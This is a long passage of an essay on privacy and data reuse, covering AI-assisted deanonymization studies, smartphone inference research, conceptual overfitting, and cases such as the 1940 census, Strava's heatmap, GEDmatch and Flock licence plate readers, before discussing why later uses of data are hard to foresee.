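The share of people the software found fell surprisingly little when it had more accounts to search. With the confidence setting relaxed so that 90 percent of its answers were right, it found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2 percent among 89,000.

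The amount a person had written mattered far more. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets by forum and had software try to match them. At the same 90 percent setting, it matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate how many people an attacker would find, because people who link to their own CV are not trying very hard to hide. The correct match was also always present in these tests, as it was in the closed group of Karlsruhe walkers. They estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the software would still find about 9 percent of those who did, with 90 percent of its answers correct.

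The conclusion that pseudonyms give no "meaningful protection" online is too sweeping for people who have left few traces. At the strictest setting, the software matched only 2.8 percent of users in the film test. The warning seems fair for people who have posted for years about their job, city and hobbies.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. It had removed some details, but some of the scientists could still be identified from their publications. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists' transcripts that mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine scientists in the same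 collection, as far as they could tell by checking the matches by hand.

Some participants had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the public release of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Another transcript seemed to describe a paper still under review. Li did not count it as a success but thought a match was probable once the paper came out. A transcript that is hard to link when it is released can therefore become easy to link later, as new material is published.

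Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to cost, not to the software noticing things that a skilled investigator would miss. The clues were already in the posts, and the people who wrote them were relying, mostly without thinking about it, on nobody having the time to put those clues together.

### What a phone reveals about its owner and their friends

A phone already combines several kinds of data about one person, including photographs, appointments, contacts and location. In the Harvard-led study *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what an app could infer from the permissions that people routinely grant.

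Researchers built an app called PRIVA-SEE and recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person received $15, and 465 finished the study. The app collected up to ten photos, 5,000 contacts, and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, plus the phone's current location. The system used two openly available language models to find sensitive facts, then selected five inferences per person that seemed specific, sensitive and likely to be right. Participants rated the accuracy of each inference and their comfort with it on a five-point scale.

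Participants rated 48.8 percent of the inferences accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, 13.1 percent somewhat inaccurate, 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate and 3.6 percent neither accurate nor inaccurate. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location, 17.4 percent money, 8.5 percent medical conditions and 2.6 percent mental health. The system correctly inferred from one participant's phone that its owner had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and was taking Concerta for it.

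Many of the inferences concerned people other than the phone's owner. In 23.9 percent of cases the subject was the user "or someone close to them", 9.6 percent concerned family or a relationship, and 2.2 percent concerned a child (these groups could overlap). One participant summed up an inference as "my sister in law is pregnant". The system had found a calendar entry containing a name and the word "ultrasound", but the sister-in-law had not granted the app any permissions.

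Some of these results are hardly inferences. The calendar in the Concerta example contained an entry celebrating two months on the drug, and in another case the system copied an insurance policy number from somebody's data. Extracting such details still matters for privacy, because until recently an app maker could not have had software read everyone's photographs and diaries.

The accuracy figures should be read with caution because they come from users' own ratings, which nobody checked independently. Some of the inferences were also easy to agree with. One described a suburban homeowner with a "moderate to high" income and probably dependents, which fits a great many Americans. The study did not test how much of the agreement came from this vagueness, which it could have done by having participants rate inferences drawn from a stranger's phone.

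Radway and colleagues argue that a large company would do better than they did, with more photos, more computing power and models trained for the job. A third of the recorded inaccuracies were wrong assumptions about income, such as those made by the crude shortcut of judging people by how rich their neighbourhood was. The sample contained unusually many people on low incomes, so this shortcut might fail less often elsewhere.

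Radway and colleagues compare their results with a 24.4 percent accuracy figure for data brokers, firms that compile and sell consumer profiles, but that figure measures a different task. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, took web users whom brokers had labelled as men aged 25 to 54 and checked the labels against a survey panel. On average, 24.4 percent of the labels were correct. Picking internet users at random would have been slightly more accurate, since about 26.5 percent of them are men in that age range.

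The brokers had to answer a question the researchers chose, while PRIVA-SEE could select what to infer about each person. Neumann and colleagues found that 87.4 percent of the people whom brokers had labelled as interested in sport were labelled correctly. But about 67 percent of Australians, the population in question, are interested in sport anyway, so this figure does not show that the brokers did much better than PRIVA-SEE.

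After seeing their results, 52 percent of the PRIVA-SEE participants said they would change how they grant permissions, although some may have said so to please the researchers. The participants already knew which data they were handing over, but 14 percent said they now understood better what others could infer from that data.

### Does everything reveal everything?

Results like these encourage the belief that AI can infer anything about anyone from any piece of data. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this belief "everything from everything". They think it is badly overstated and attribute it to a habit they call conceptual overfitting. If the belief were true, laws that give extra protection to sensitive data, such as health records, would be pointless, because anyone could recover the same facts from shopping lists.

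In machine learning, ordinary overfitting happens when a model learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. In conceptual overfitting, developers force a complicated idea, such as depression or political orientation, onto whatever data they have, even if the data capture little of it. The model may then do well on new examples without measuring what its developers claim it measures.

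Engelmann and Nissenbaum trace developers' reliance on what is convenient through three stages of development. When collecting data, developers use what is easy to get. They then need labels to treat as the right answers, known as the ground truth, and often settle for convenient ones. In a well-known study, online workers filled in a depression questionnaire, and software was trained to link their scores to the colours in their social media photos. The software learned to predict a questionnaire result, but a clinician making a diagnosis would also use interviews and a medical history. At the evaluation stage, developers report an accuracy score and treat a high one as proof that the model works.

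Errors compound in what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping, in which one inference becomes the input for another. In one study, software used a phone's motion sensor to infer how a person was moving, then used the movement to infer how they felt. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64 percent of the time.

They also question a claim that software can tell Democrats from Republicans by their faces with 72 percent accuracy, citing a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues. The fact that faces are easy to collect is no reason to think they reveal political views. The two labels also leave out independents and treat a person's views as fixed. The 72 percent accuracy is modest, since random guessing would be right half the time in a group split evenly between the parties. In such a group, if the software is wrong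 equally often about each party, its answer supplies about 0.14 bits of the one bit needed to determine which party someone supports. The Karlsruhe network, by contrast, supplied nearly all the information needed to identify a walker.

Yet 0.14 bits is still some information. As its title states, the study by Kosinski and colleagues used expressionless faces and controlled for demographics and self-presentation. The software was therefore probably not just guessing age, sex and ethnicity, which are related to how Americans vote. There may be a real statistical association that nobody can explain. Engelmann and Nissenbaum have a strong case against saying that the software detects political orientation, but a weaker one against someone who only wants to send campaign leaflets to people slightly more likely than average to welcome them and doesn't care why it works.

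An inference can also succeed without a sensible link between the data and the conclusion. Gichoya's networks predicted patients' self-reported race very well from chest X-rays, although nobody had a theory of how an X-ray could show it. Conceptual overfitting seems a much more serious objection when the label itself is doubtful, as with depression or emotion, than when it is a plain fact, such as who walked past a router or who wrote a set of forum posts.

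A good deal can be inferred from combinations of data that nobody expected to matter, though not "everything from everything". Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept this and agree that AI poses serious problems for laws based only on the type of data. They want rules that also consider who receives the data and on what terms.

### Whether false inferences do less harm

A false inference can still do damage, although it cannot expose a secret. Pan argues that drawing an inference can harm people even if nobody ever uses it, partly because someone has learned something private about them. That argument is much weaker when the inference is wrong.

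Participants in the PRIVA-SEE study were somewhat or very comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate inferences but only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant whose income the system had overestimated wrote, "I am so broke", and worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. A few others were pleased that the system had overestimated their wealth or importance.

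The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak, at 0.263, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. This correlation does not necessarily mean that accurate inferences are harmless. Some accurate inferences were obvious or already public, such as a job listed on LinkedIn. When people disliked an accurate inference, 65.3 percent of their explanations mentioned that it was sensitive or private. Comfort is also not a measure of harm, because the participants knew that the researchers would delete the results and that nobody would act on them.

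A false inference can do as much harm as a true one, or more, when somebody acts on it. It can push a person into revealing a private fact that no one had inferred. The Sacramento man whom deputies wrongly accused of growing cannabis would have had to tell the police about his spinal injury to clear his name.

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) tested 15 data brokers and found that these mistakes were more common in profiles of poorer people. The brokers were also less likely to have profiled poorer people at all.

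False inferences are also harder to foresee than true ones. A reviewer can estimate what a data set might reveal by testing it, as the Karlsruhe team did with Wi-Fi. But no such test would have predicted that a police department would treat a spinal patient's electricity bill as evidence of growing cannabis, because that depended on what the police were willing to believe.

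## How organisations put existing data to new uses

The Sacramento police only had to ask the utility for meter readings it already held. Many new uses of data begin this way, when one organisation wants an answer and another has kept the relevant records.

### From exception to routine

Function creep, the gradual and contested kind of shift in purpose, often happens in five steps. Suppose a factory installs card readers at its gate to keep strangers out. The system logs every entry in case of a theft. Later, the personnel department gets access to the log. When an epidemic makes it urgent to know who was in the building with an infected colleague, managers make an exception to the rule that the log is only for security. The epidemic ends, but nobody withdraws the access, and a year later supervisors are using the log to catch people who arrive late.

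This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Keeping the log costs almost nothing, and the exception is probably right. But managers had to justify the exception only when they made it, and it can continue without further justification. The historian Margo Anderson, in *Public Management of Big Data*, quotes a White House report on how tempting it is to reuse citizens' data, "especially in times of national emergency". In real cases, some steps may be missing or happen in a different order.

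### What makes a change "creep"

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, meaning what the system is supposed to do. Each step looks like a bit more of the same, but the result is different in kind, and people could reasonably object if they noticed.

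Innovation and function creep both change what a system does. Koops argues that in function creep, unlike innovation, nobody has properly acknowledged that the change is a transformation and needs discussing. If a factory tells its workers that it wants to base pay on the gate log and negotiates with them about it, that is innovation, though possibly a bad one, whereas drifting into the same practice is function creep. Calling a change function creep is therefore partly a criticism of the failure to debate it.

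Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that talk of function creep treats repurposing as an exception when it is normal. In his view, face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed". He thinks that such talk flatters designers by implying that they could control how a system is used if they were more careful. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, quoted in Carrigan's *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015), comes close to this position when he points out that the same statistical tools are used to assess credit risk and to look for terrorists.

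Kornweitz also argues that suspicion of a new use can cause harm before the use exists. The UN's World Food Programme kept biometric records of people receiving food aid, which local partners helped to collect. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to the United States. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal records, but the workers were still in danger because the government might believe otherwise.

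Kornweitz is right that very little in a stored record ties it to its first purpose. An employer can use a list of card swipes equally well for security and for docking pay. But how common repurposing is does not settle whether it is objectionable, and Koops's definition does not imply that function creep is rare. Treating every new use as the normal working of the system also makes it harder to say what distinguishes a harmful use.

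The word "proper" in Koops's definition is open to dispute. A system's owner usually decides what the system is supposed to do, and can describe that purpose broadly enough to cover almost anything. The definition can't settle a disagreement about the purpose, but it helps people see what they are disagreeing about.

### The census of 1940

The US Census Bureau collects people's answers to produce statistics. Officials realised early that people answer more fully if the answers cannot hurt them. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required", and a 1929 law restricted the answers to statistical purposes and barred anyone from using them to a respondent's detriment. But *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022) explains that for most of the country's history the law also set out ways to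 release individual answers, and that Congress removed most of these only in 1976.

In 1942 the army forced more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Data from the 1940 census helped the army find them. Soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau copied the punched cards of everyone recorded as Japanese. It then produced special tables for the army and sent one of its chief statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to the San Francisco headquarters where officers were planning the removal. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, quotes the War Department's report, which called the 1940 census "the most important single source of information prior to the evacuation". A Justice Department official who worked at the headquarters later recalled a census officer showing him exactly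 how many Japanese Americans lived in each city block.

These tables contained no names. In 1980 the bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, argued that the law had therefore not forbidden them. Okamura replied that the counts alone were enough to carry out a plan thoroughly detrimental to the people counted, and that no court had endorsed Barabba's reading. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, call such tables "meso data", meaning totals for areas so small that somebody can use them to find and target a group. A law that protects only names does little to stop an army from using these totals to remove people street by street.

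The bureau also released names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes what Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found in 2007. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The bureau supplied them in seven days, and the speed suggested to Seltzer that officials had done this before. The list covered 79 people, according to HeraldNet. The stated reason was a threat against President Roosevelt that a man had allegedly made on a train 17 months earlier. By the time of the request, he was in hospital with schizophrenia. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the bureau had released names of Japanese Americans elsewhere, and could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

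The release of names was legal because Congress had suspended confidentiality, and efforts to remove that protection began well before the United States entered the war. In late 1939, the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies drafted a bill to give themselves access to individual census records. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, explained that the Census Bureau kept refusing requests, including one about a Japanese American. The bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the bill, and the administration dropped it, partly because it feared that people would stop answering the census. In early 1941, the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, was working to give the agencies access within days of his appointment.

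Capt's bill passed the Senate and stalled in the House. After Pearl Harbor he asked for an executive order, failed to get one, and arranged an amendment to a war powers bill, which became law in March 1942. The demand for the data was already more than two years old, and the emergency removed the opposition to it.

Agencies soon used the confidentiality exception routinely. In *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, Anderson and Seltzer (2009) counted at least 31 requests for confidential data in the first 96 days after the president issued the necessary regulations. Most came from the War Production Board, and businesses seem to have accepted the releases used for war planning. Before long, agencies often contacted census officials directly instead of going through the Commerce Department. Congress let the exception lapse in 1947.

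People had plenty of warning that census data could be put to other uses. In 1918 the bureau gave the authorities information about several hundred young men to help prosecute draft evaders. In February 1942 the *New York Times* reported that officials wanted the census answers of "Japanese and others" to track down people who had escaped removal. Because the plan was reported publicly, it does not fit well with the word "imperceptibly" in Koops's definition. The change became hard to see only later, when, according to Okamura, publicity for later censuses praised the bureau for having refused to give the army names but did not mention the tables.

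It is harder to say how much of the harm the census caused. Roosevelt had already authorised the removal, and the army would probably have carried it out without census tables, though more slowly and with more people missed.

### Strava's map of everyone's runs

Strava is an app that records people's runs and bicycle rides by GPS so they can track their training and compare times with friends. In November 2017 the company published a world map built from about a billion of these recordings. Paths with more activity appeared brighter. The map showed no names, and Strava left out activities that users had marked as private.

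In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that Strava's map of users' activity could be used to find military bases. Individual routes were hard to pick out in cities, where thousands of joggers' tracks overlapped. But in rural Afghanistan and the Syrian desert, hardly anyone used Strava except foreign soldiers, so a bright loop in a dark area was probably a soldier's running route inside the perimeter of a base. The map also showed routes between sites.

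Identifying military bases from Strava's map needed no new algorithm. It worked because almost everyone recorded in those places belonged to the same group, which is an unusual base rate. The map was meso data in Anderson and Seltzer's sense, and combining a billion outings protected individual runners but still exposed the bases.

Nobody seems to have traced an attack to Strava's map, but the Pentagon was concerned enough to ban location-tracking features on devices in operational areas in August 2018. The same recordings have also been useful to transport planners. Strava had already been supplying them with anonymised data, which they used to see where people cycle, and cyclists may get better bike lanes as a result.

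In July 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of gaps in the Defense Department's policies on internet-connected devices, a category that included wearable fitness trackers. But the department had itself handed out thousands of trackers in a 2013 fitness programme, and the warning covered the whole category of devices and did not predict that a sports company would publish a map.

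### Family trees and murder cases

GEDmatch is a website where people can upload their consumer DNA test results to look for relatives who tested with other companies. Two hobbyists started it in 2010 to help with family history.

In 2018 Californian investigators used a genealogy website to look for the Golden State Killer, who had committed at least 13 murders and dozens of rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. They uploaded a profile made from crime-scene DNA, as if the killer had joined the site. The site's software compares profiles at hundreds of thousands of points and looks for long matching stretches, which indicate a shared ancestor. The search found distant cousins of the killer. Genealogists traced the cousins' family trees back to common ancestors and then forward to living descendants, whom they narrowed down by age, sex and where they had lived. This led to Joseph DeAngelo, a former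 police officer. Police collected DNA that he had left on a car door and in his rubbish, and a conventional test confirmed the match. He pleaded guilty in 2020.

The police did not need the owner's permission to search the site because it was open to anyone with a DNA profile. The killer did not have to be in the database, because relatives share DNA. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018) that about 60 percent of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative in a database of 1.28 million people. They calculated that a database covering about 2 percent of a population could provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. A person who uploads a profile therefore exposes hundreds of relatives to identification, most of whom they have never met.

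One murder case shows both the harm and the benefit of searching genealogy databases for suspects. In 1996 somebody killed Angie Dodge in Idaho Falls, and a court convicted a local man, Christopher Tapp, who had confessed under pressure. In 2014 police searched an older genealogy database for relatives of the man whose DNA was at the scene. A partial match led them to Michael Usry, a film-maker in New Orleans, who spent about a month under suspicion before a DNA test cleared him. In 2019 a search through GEDmatch led police to Brian Dripps, who confessed. A judge then exonerated Tapp, who had spent 20 years in prison. The later search was better because it used far more of the genome. In both searches a direct DNA test caught or could have caught a false lead, whereas the Sacramento police had no equivalent test for suspicions based on an electricity bill.

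The rules for police searches changed quickly once genetic genealogy had worked. After DeAngelo's arrest, GEDmatch told users that police could search the site for suspects in murders and sexual assaults. Within months, its owners let police in Utah use it to find someone who had choked an elderly woman in a church, a serious crime that fell outside those two categories. Users complained, and in May 2019 the site excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in. That summer, a Florida judge issued a warrant letting a detective search the whole database, including people who had not opted in. Police have since used genetic genealogy in hundreds of cases.

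The Usry case had been in the news since 2015, so the danger of a false lead was public knowledge. GEDmatch also pointed out in 2018 that it had always told users in its policy that others might use their data for purposes besides genealogy. This was true, but the warning was so broad that users could learn very little from it.

### Licence plate readers

Automated licence plate readers instantly compare each passing car's plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). The company Flock Safety usually markets the cameras to towns as a way to stop carjackings or find missing people, according to 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide*.

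In 2025 it emerged that local officers were searching Flock camera data on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people. Stanley (2025) explains in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that Flock lets each department share its data with others across the country, so one cooperative officer can search for a car nationwide. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, which can include sharing Flock data. A town that bought cameras to catch car thieves may never have discussed their use for deportation, which is close to what Koops means by a skipped debate.

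In May 2025 an official in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". EFF found that the second search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. If his account is accurate, the search was not function creep, because finding missing people is one of the cameras' purposes.

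Records that EFF later obtained contradict the sheriff. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", logged evidence of a self-managed abortion and asked prosecutors about possibly charging the woman. The family's fears may still have been genuine, but deputies were also investigating the abortion. The dispute shows how much can depend on the purpose someone enters for a search. It also shows that a change in the law can create a new use for an old sensor. Texas police would have had much less reason to run such a search before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

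The woman lost privacy, and so did any immigrants whom officers traced, though it is not known how many they traced. The cameras also help police investigate crimes that almost everyone wants solved. In a recent Alabama case, police used them to track a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex.

That case is also part of an unresolved argument about whether police need a warrant. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes two conflicting decisions by federal judges. In October 2026 Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a search that a deputy had run apparently only because a car had a Californian plate. The search had returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. In November Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, declined to follow her ruling, reasoning that each record is only a snapshot of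 a car on a public road and that a court must not speculate about what the network may become.

Both judges have a point, because one sighting of a car reveals almost nothing, while fifty can reveal where somebody sleeps and works. Neither case concerned immigration or abortion, and neither decision binds other courts. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the Oklahoma ruling. *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports that House Democrats have demanded that ICE explain how it uses the data, but few details are public.

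Stanley thinks the immigration searches should not have surprised anyone. In 2019, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California published documents showing that ICE was already using plate data from a competing system. The warnings about abortion now concern what police might do next. The Barbed Wire (2025) points out that several Texas counties have tried to ban travel to other states for an abortion, and that if such bans took effect, little would stop police from using plate readers to enforce them.

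### Birds on the weather radar

After four cases like these, a ban on new uses may look attractive. It would have been expensive.

Meteorologists use radar to find rain, but birds reflect radio waves too. Radar operators in the Second World War saw echoes they could not explain and called them "angels", and in 1945 the British biologists David Lack and George Varley reported that some of them were birds. The bird echoes that weather forecasters treat as clutter are data for ornithologists, and the US weather service has unintentionally been archiving them since the 1990s.

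In *Seasonal abundance and survival of North America's migratory avifauna determined by weather radar* (2018), Adriaan Dokter and colleagues used 143 of these radars to estimate that about four billion birds enter the United States from Canada each autumn. A year later, in *Decline of the North American avifauna*, Kenneth Rosenberg and colleagues combined long-running bird surveys with radar records. The surveys indicated that the continent had lost nearly three billion birds since 1970, and the radar independently showed that the mass of birds migrating in spring fell by about 14 percent between 2007 and 2017. This check was possible only because the weather service had kept its old scans.

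In the 1950s, the US Navy began laying microphones on the seabed to listen for Soviet submarines, and they also picked up whales. In the early 1990s, with the Cold War over, the Navy let civilian scientists listen. Christopher Clark of Cornell University followed a single blue whale for 43 days. William Watkins and colleagues tracked another whale for 12 years by its call, at about 52 hertz, which no other whale seemed to share. In 1993, geologists used the same microphones to detect a volcanic eruption on the floor of the Pacific while it was happening.

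These are good arguments against banning all new uses of sensor data, but weaker ones against restricting new uses of data about people. Purpose limitation, the European rule against incompatible new uses, covers only personal data, so it would not stop anyone from counting birds. Tapp's exoneration is a better example of what a stricter rule on data about people could prevent.

Kornweitz gives another example of reuse. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that scored patients' health risks, and found that it used past spending on a patient as a proxy for medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients, the software rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. It did not use race as an input, so the researchers could find the bias only by adding data on race and using the scores for a purpose the software's makers had not planned. A strict ban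 on new uses would have protected the patients' records, but it would also have prevented the researchers from checking the software for bias.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In all four cases, people found a new use for data that others had already collected. Technology mattered less than one might expect. Genetic genealogy needed a technical advance, and searching thousands of camera networks at once requires suitable software, but the army needed only a table of counts, and Ruser just had to look at a map.

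The cases differ in who could have refused the new use. Congress had to vote before the bureau could legally release names, and for two years it didn't. With plate readers, thousands of police departments each decide what to share, and one careless department can undo its neighbours' caution. GEDmatch's owners could set their own rules until a judge overrode them. Once Strava's map was published, people could use it without asking anyone to make an exception, so the case fits the five steps badly.

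These cases also differ in how far anyone could undo the new use of the data. Congress restored census confidentiality in 1947, and GEDmatch could exclude its users from searches overnight. Strava could alter its map, but not the copies other people had already saved.

These cases don't show how often organisations put stored data to new uses, because each was included only after a new use occurred and somebody noticed. There may be a great many databases that sat untouched until their owners deleted them, and those would not have made the news. Some new uses also stay hidden. The Census Bureau had no record of giving the Secret Service those 79 names, and Anderson and Seltzer found the proof 64 years later only because a clerk in another office had kept copies of the memos. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list a set of databases before anyone knew whether they would be reused,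 and then follow every one.

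## Why later uses are hard to list in advance

The owner of a database might try to list every use that anyone could later make of it, and then guard against the harmful ones. The list would almost certainly be incomplete. The reasons for the gaps matter, because the owner could fill some of them by thinking harder or asking more people, but others would be impossible to fill.

### Merton's five sources of surprise

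In a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions: ignorance, error, immediate interest, basic values and self-defeating predictions.

The obvious reason later uses are hard to list is ignorance. Hospitals that stored chest X-rays didn't know that the images contained information about race. Merton pointed out that ignorance is often reasonable, because finding things out takes time that people need for something else. A hospital that tested its X-rays for every fact they might reveal would have few staff left to treat patients.

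Google's Street View project involved both error and immediate interest in the data. From May 2007, Google sent cars to photograph streets in thirty countries. The cars also carried Wi-Fi receivers, which recorded the names and hardware addresses of private networks, along with emails, passwords and other data passing over them, according to *FCC Investigation of Google Street View* by the American privacy group EPIC. TechRadar's *FCC claims Google employees knew of Street View's data collection* reports that one engineer designed the software to do this because he thought the data might be useful for other Google services.

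According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, the engineer had considered privacy but dismissed the problem because the cars would not stay near any one person for long and Google would not show its users the raw data. This may be an example of an error Merton thought was common, which is to carry a habit of thought into a situation where it no longer works. A passing camera usually records little about a person in a second, but a receiver can pick up a whole password in that time.

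Immediate interest means wanting the expected result so much that one doesn't look at the others. In Google's Street View project, the engineer's design document included a reminder to discuss privacy with a company lawyer. International Business Times' *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data* reports that this discussion never took place before the project went ahead. Engineers could change the project's code without a manager's approval, so nothing required them to have the discussion first. France later fined Google 100,000 euros. The US communications regulator, the FCC, took no action over the interception itself because it found no clear precedent. Its 2012 notice, *Google Inc*, proposed a $25,000 penalty for failing to answer its inquiry.

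Basic values cause surprises when people treat a principle as reason enough to act. New York's taxi records became public through a freedom of information request, which officials are supposed to honour without asking why people want the records. The example fits only loosely, because someone tried to disguise the cab numbers and so had foreseen at least one danger.

A self-defeating prediction prevents what it describes by changing people's behaviour. Researchers warned that anyone nearby could read Wi-Fi beamforming feedback, and the 2026 privacy amendment now provides for encrypting it. If manufacturers adopt the amendment widely, the warning may look wrong in ten years, possibly because people acted on it.

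Merton's list helps sort surprises after they happen. Nearly any surprise fits under one of the headings, and Street View fits under two, so nobody can use the list to predict which database will cause trouble. It is more useful as a reminder that people can fail to anticipate a harm even when they have all the information they need. The Street View engineer knew what he was collecting, and a meeting with a lawyer would have helped more than a better forecast.

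### The dilemma of control

Merton's headings leave out timing, which is central to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions were seldom met at the same time. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of this dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the early stages, when people can control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once people can see the harm, controlling the technology is expensive and takes a long time.

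*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. People in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but change is difficult because other technologies depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology gains supporters with an interest in keeping it. Wi-Fi has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Engineers could have encrypted beamforming feedback fairly easily before anyone sold a device that used it, but now routers and laptops must both support the change.

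Lead in petrol is an awkward example for Collingridge. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) points out that people had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. In 1925, when leaded petrol was new in the United States, many experts warned about its likely health effects at a one-day hearing. An alcohol additive worked just as well, and experts had judged it cleaner. The country chose lead anyway, other countries followed, and the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Nobody could have objected to leaded petrol in 1908, because it did not exist, but by 1925 experts knew enough to oppose it while it was still easy to stop.

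In most of its case studies, the agency likewise found that warnings existed and nobody acted on them. It also examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted on a false alarm, and confirmed only four: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. These figures only partly support its conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced, because the other 84 cases were not all real dangers. Some are still undecided, and in others regulators had never acted on the alarm. The agency also picked its main cases for the lessons they offered, so those cases cannot show how often a new technology comes with a usable warning.

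Still, a few such cases, including Hart's 1989 article on electricity monitoring, are enough to show that "not enough can be known" is sometimes false. Croy objects that Collingridge treats prediction as all or nothing, when it is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of a car, because they had a century of cars to learn from. Genus and Stirling likewise note that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes. A town buying Flock's license plate readers could have looked at how immigration officers were already using a competitor's.

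*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time, that a technology has an early stage and a late one, also fits sensing poorly. Chest X-rays are more than a century old, but the software that predicts race from them is recent. A hospital with an archive of X-rays is therefore at both stages at once. Even if it waits for the technology to mature before listing the uses, a later algorithm may add another.

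The Collingridge dilemma explains well why late changes to a technology are expensive, but its account of why people know so little early on is too general. Collingridge looked for a way round the dilemma by favouring decisions that people can easily reverse.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the bolder claim that no method could produce a complete list of uses, however much time and information people had. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), which draws on work with the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, he asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. People can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, stab somebody or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch.

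Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no step-by-step procedure can list all the uses or, in general, find a new one. In *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014), he goes further and calls the uses "infinite" and "un-orderable".

Kauffman's main interest is evolution. A physicist can state every possible position and speed of a set of billiard balls, and needs to do so before calculating where they will go. In a cell, a molecule that does one job may turn out to be useful for another, and natural selection may then preserve the new function. Kauffman argues that this changes the set of things the organism can do, so nobody can write equations that predict evolution. He thinks the same is true of economies and legal systems.

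The conclusion about screwdrivers is stronger than the argument for it. A computer may be able to list a collection even if it is endless and has no natural order. For example, it could print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with one character, then two, and so on. Any use that can be described in words would eventually appear, including "find army bases from jogging routes", which could have appeared before Strava existed. But there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Almost all are gibberish, and the computer would have no reliable rule for picking out those that describe something a person could do and might want to do.

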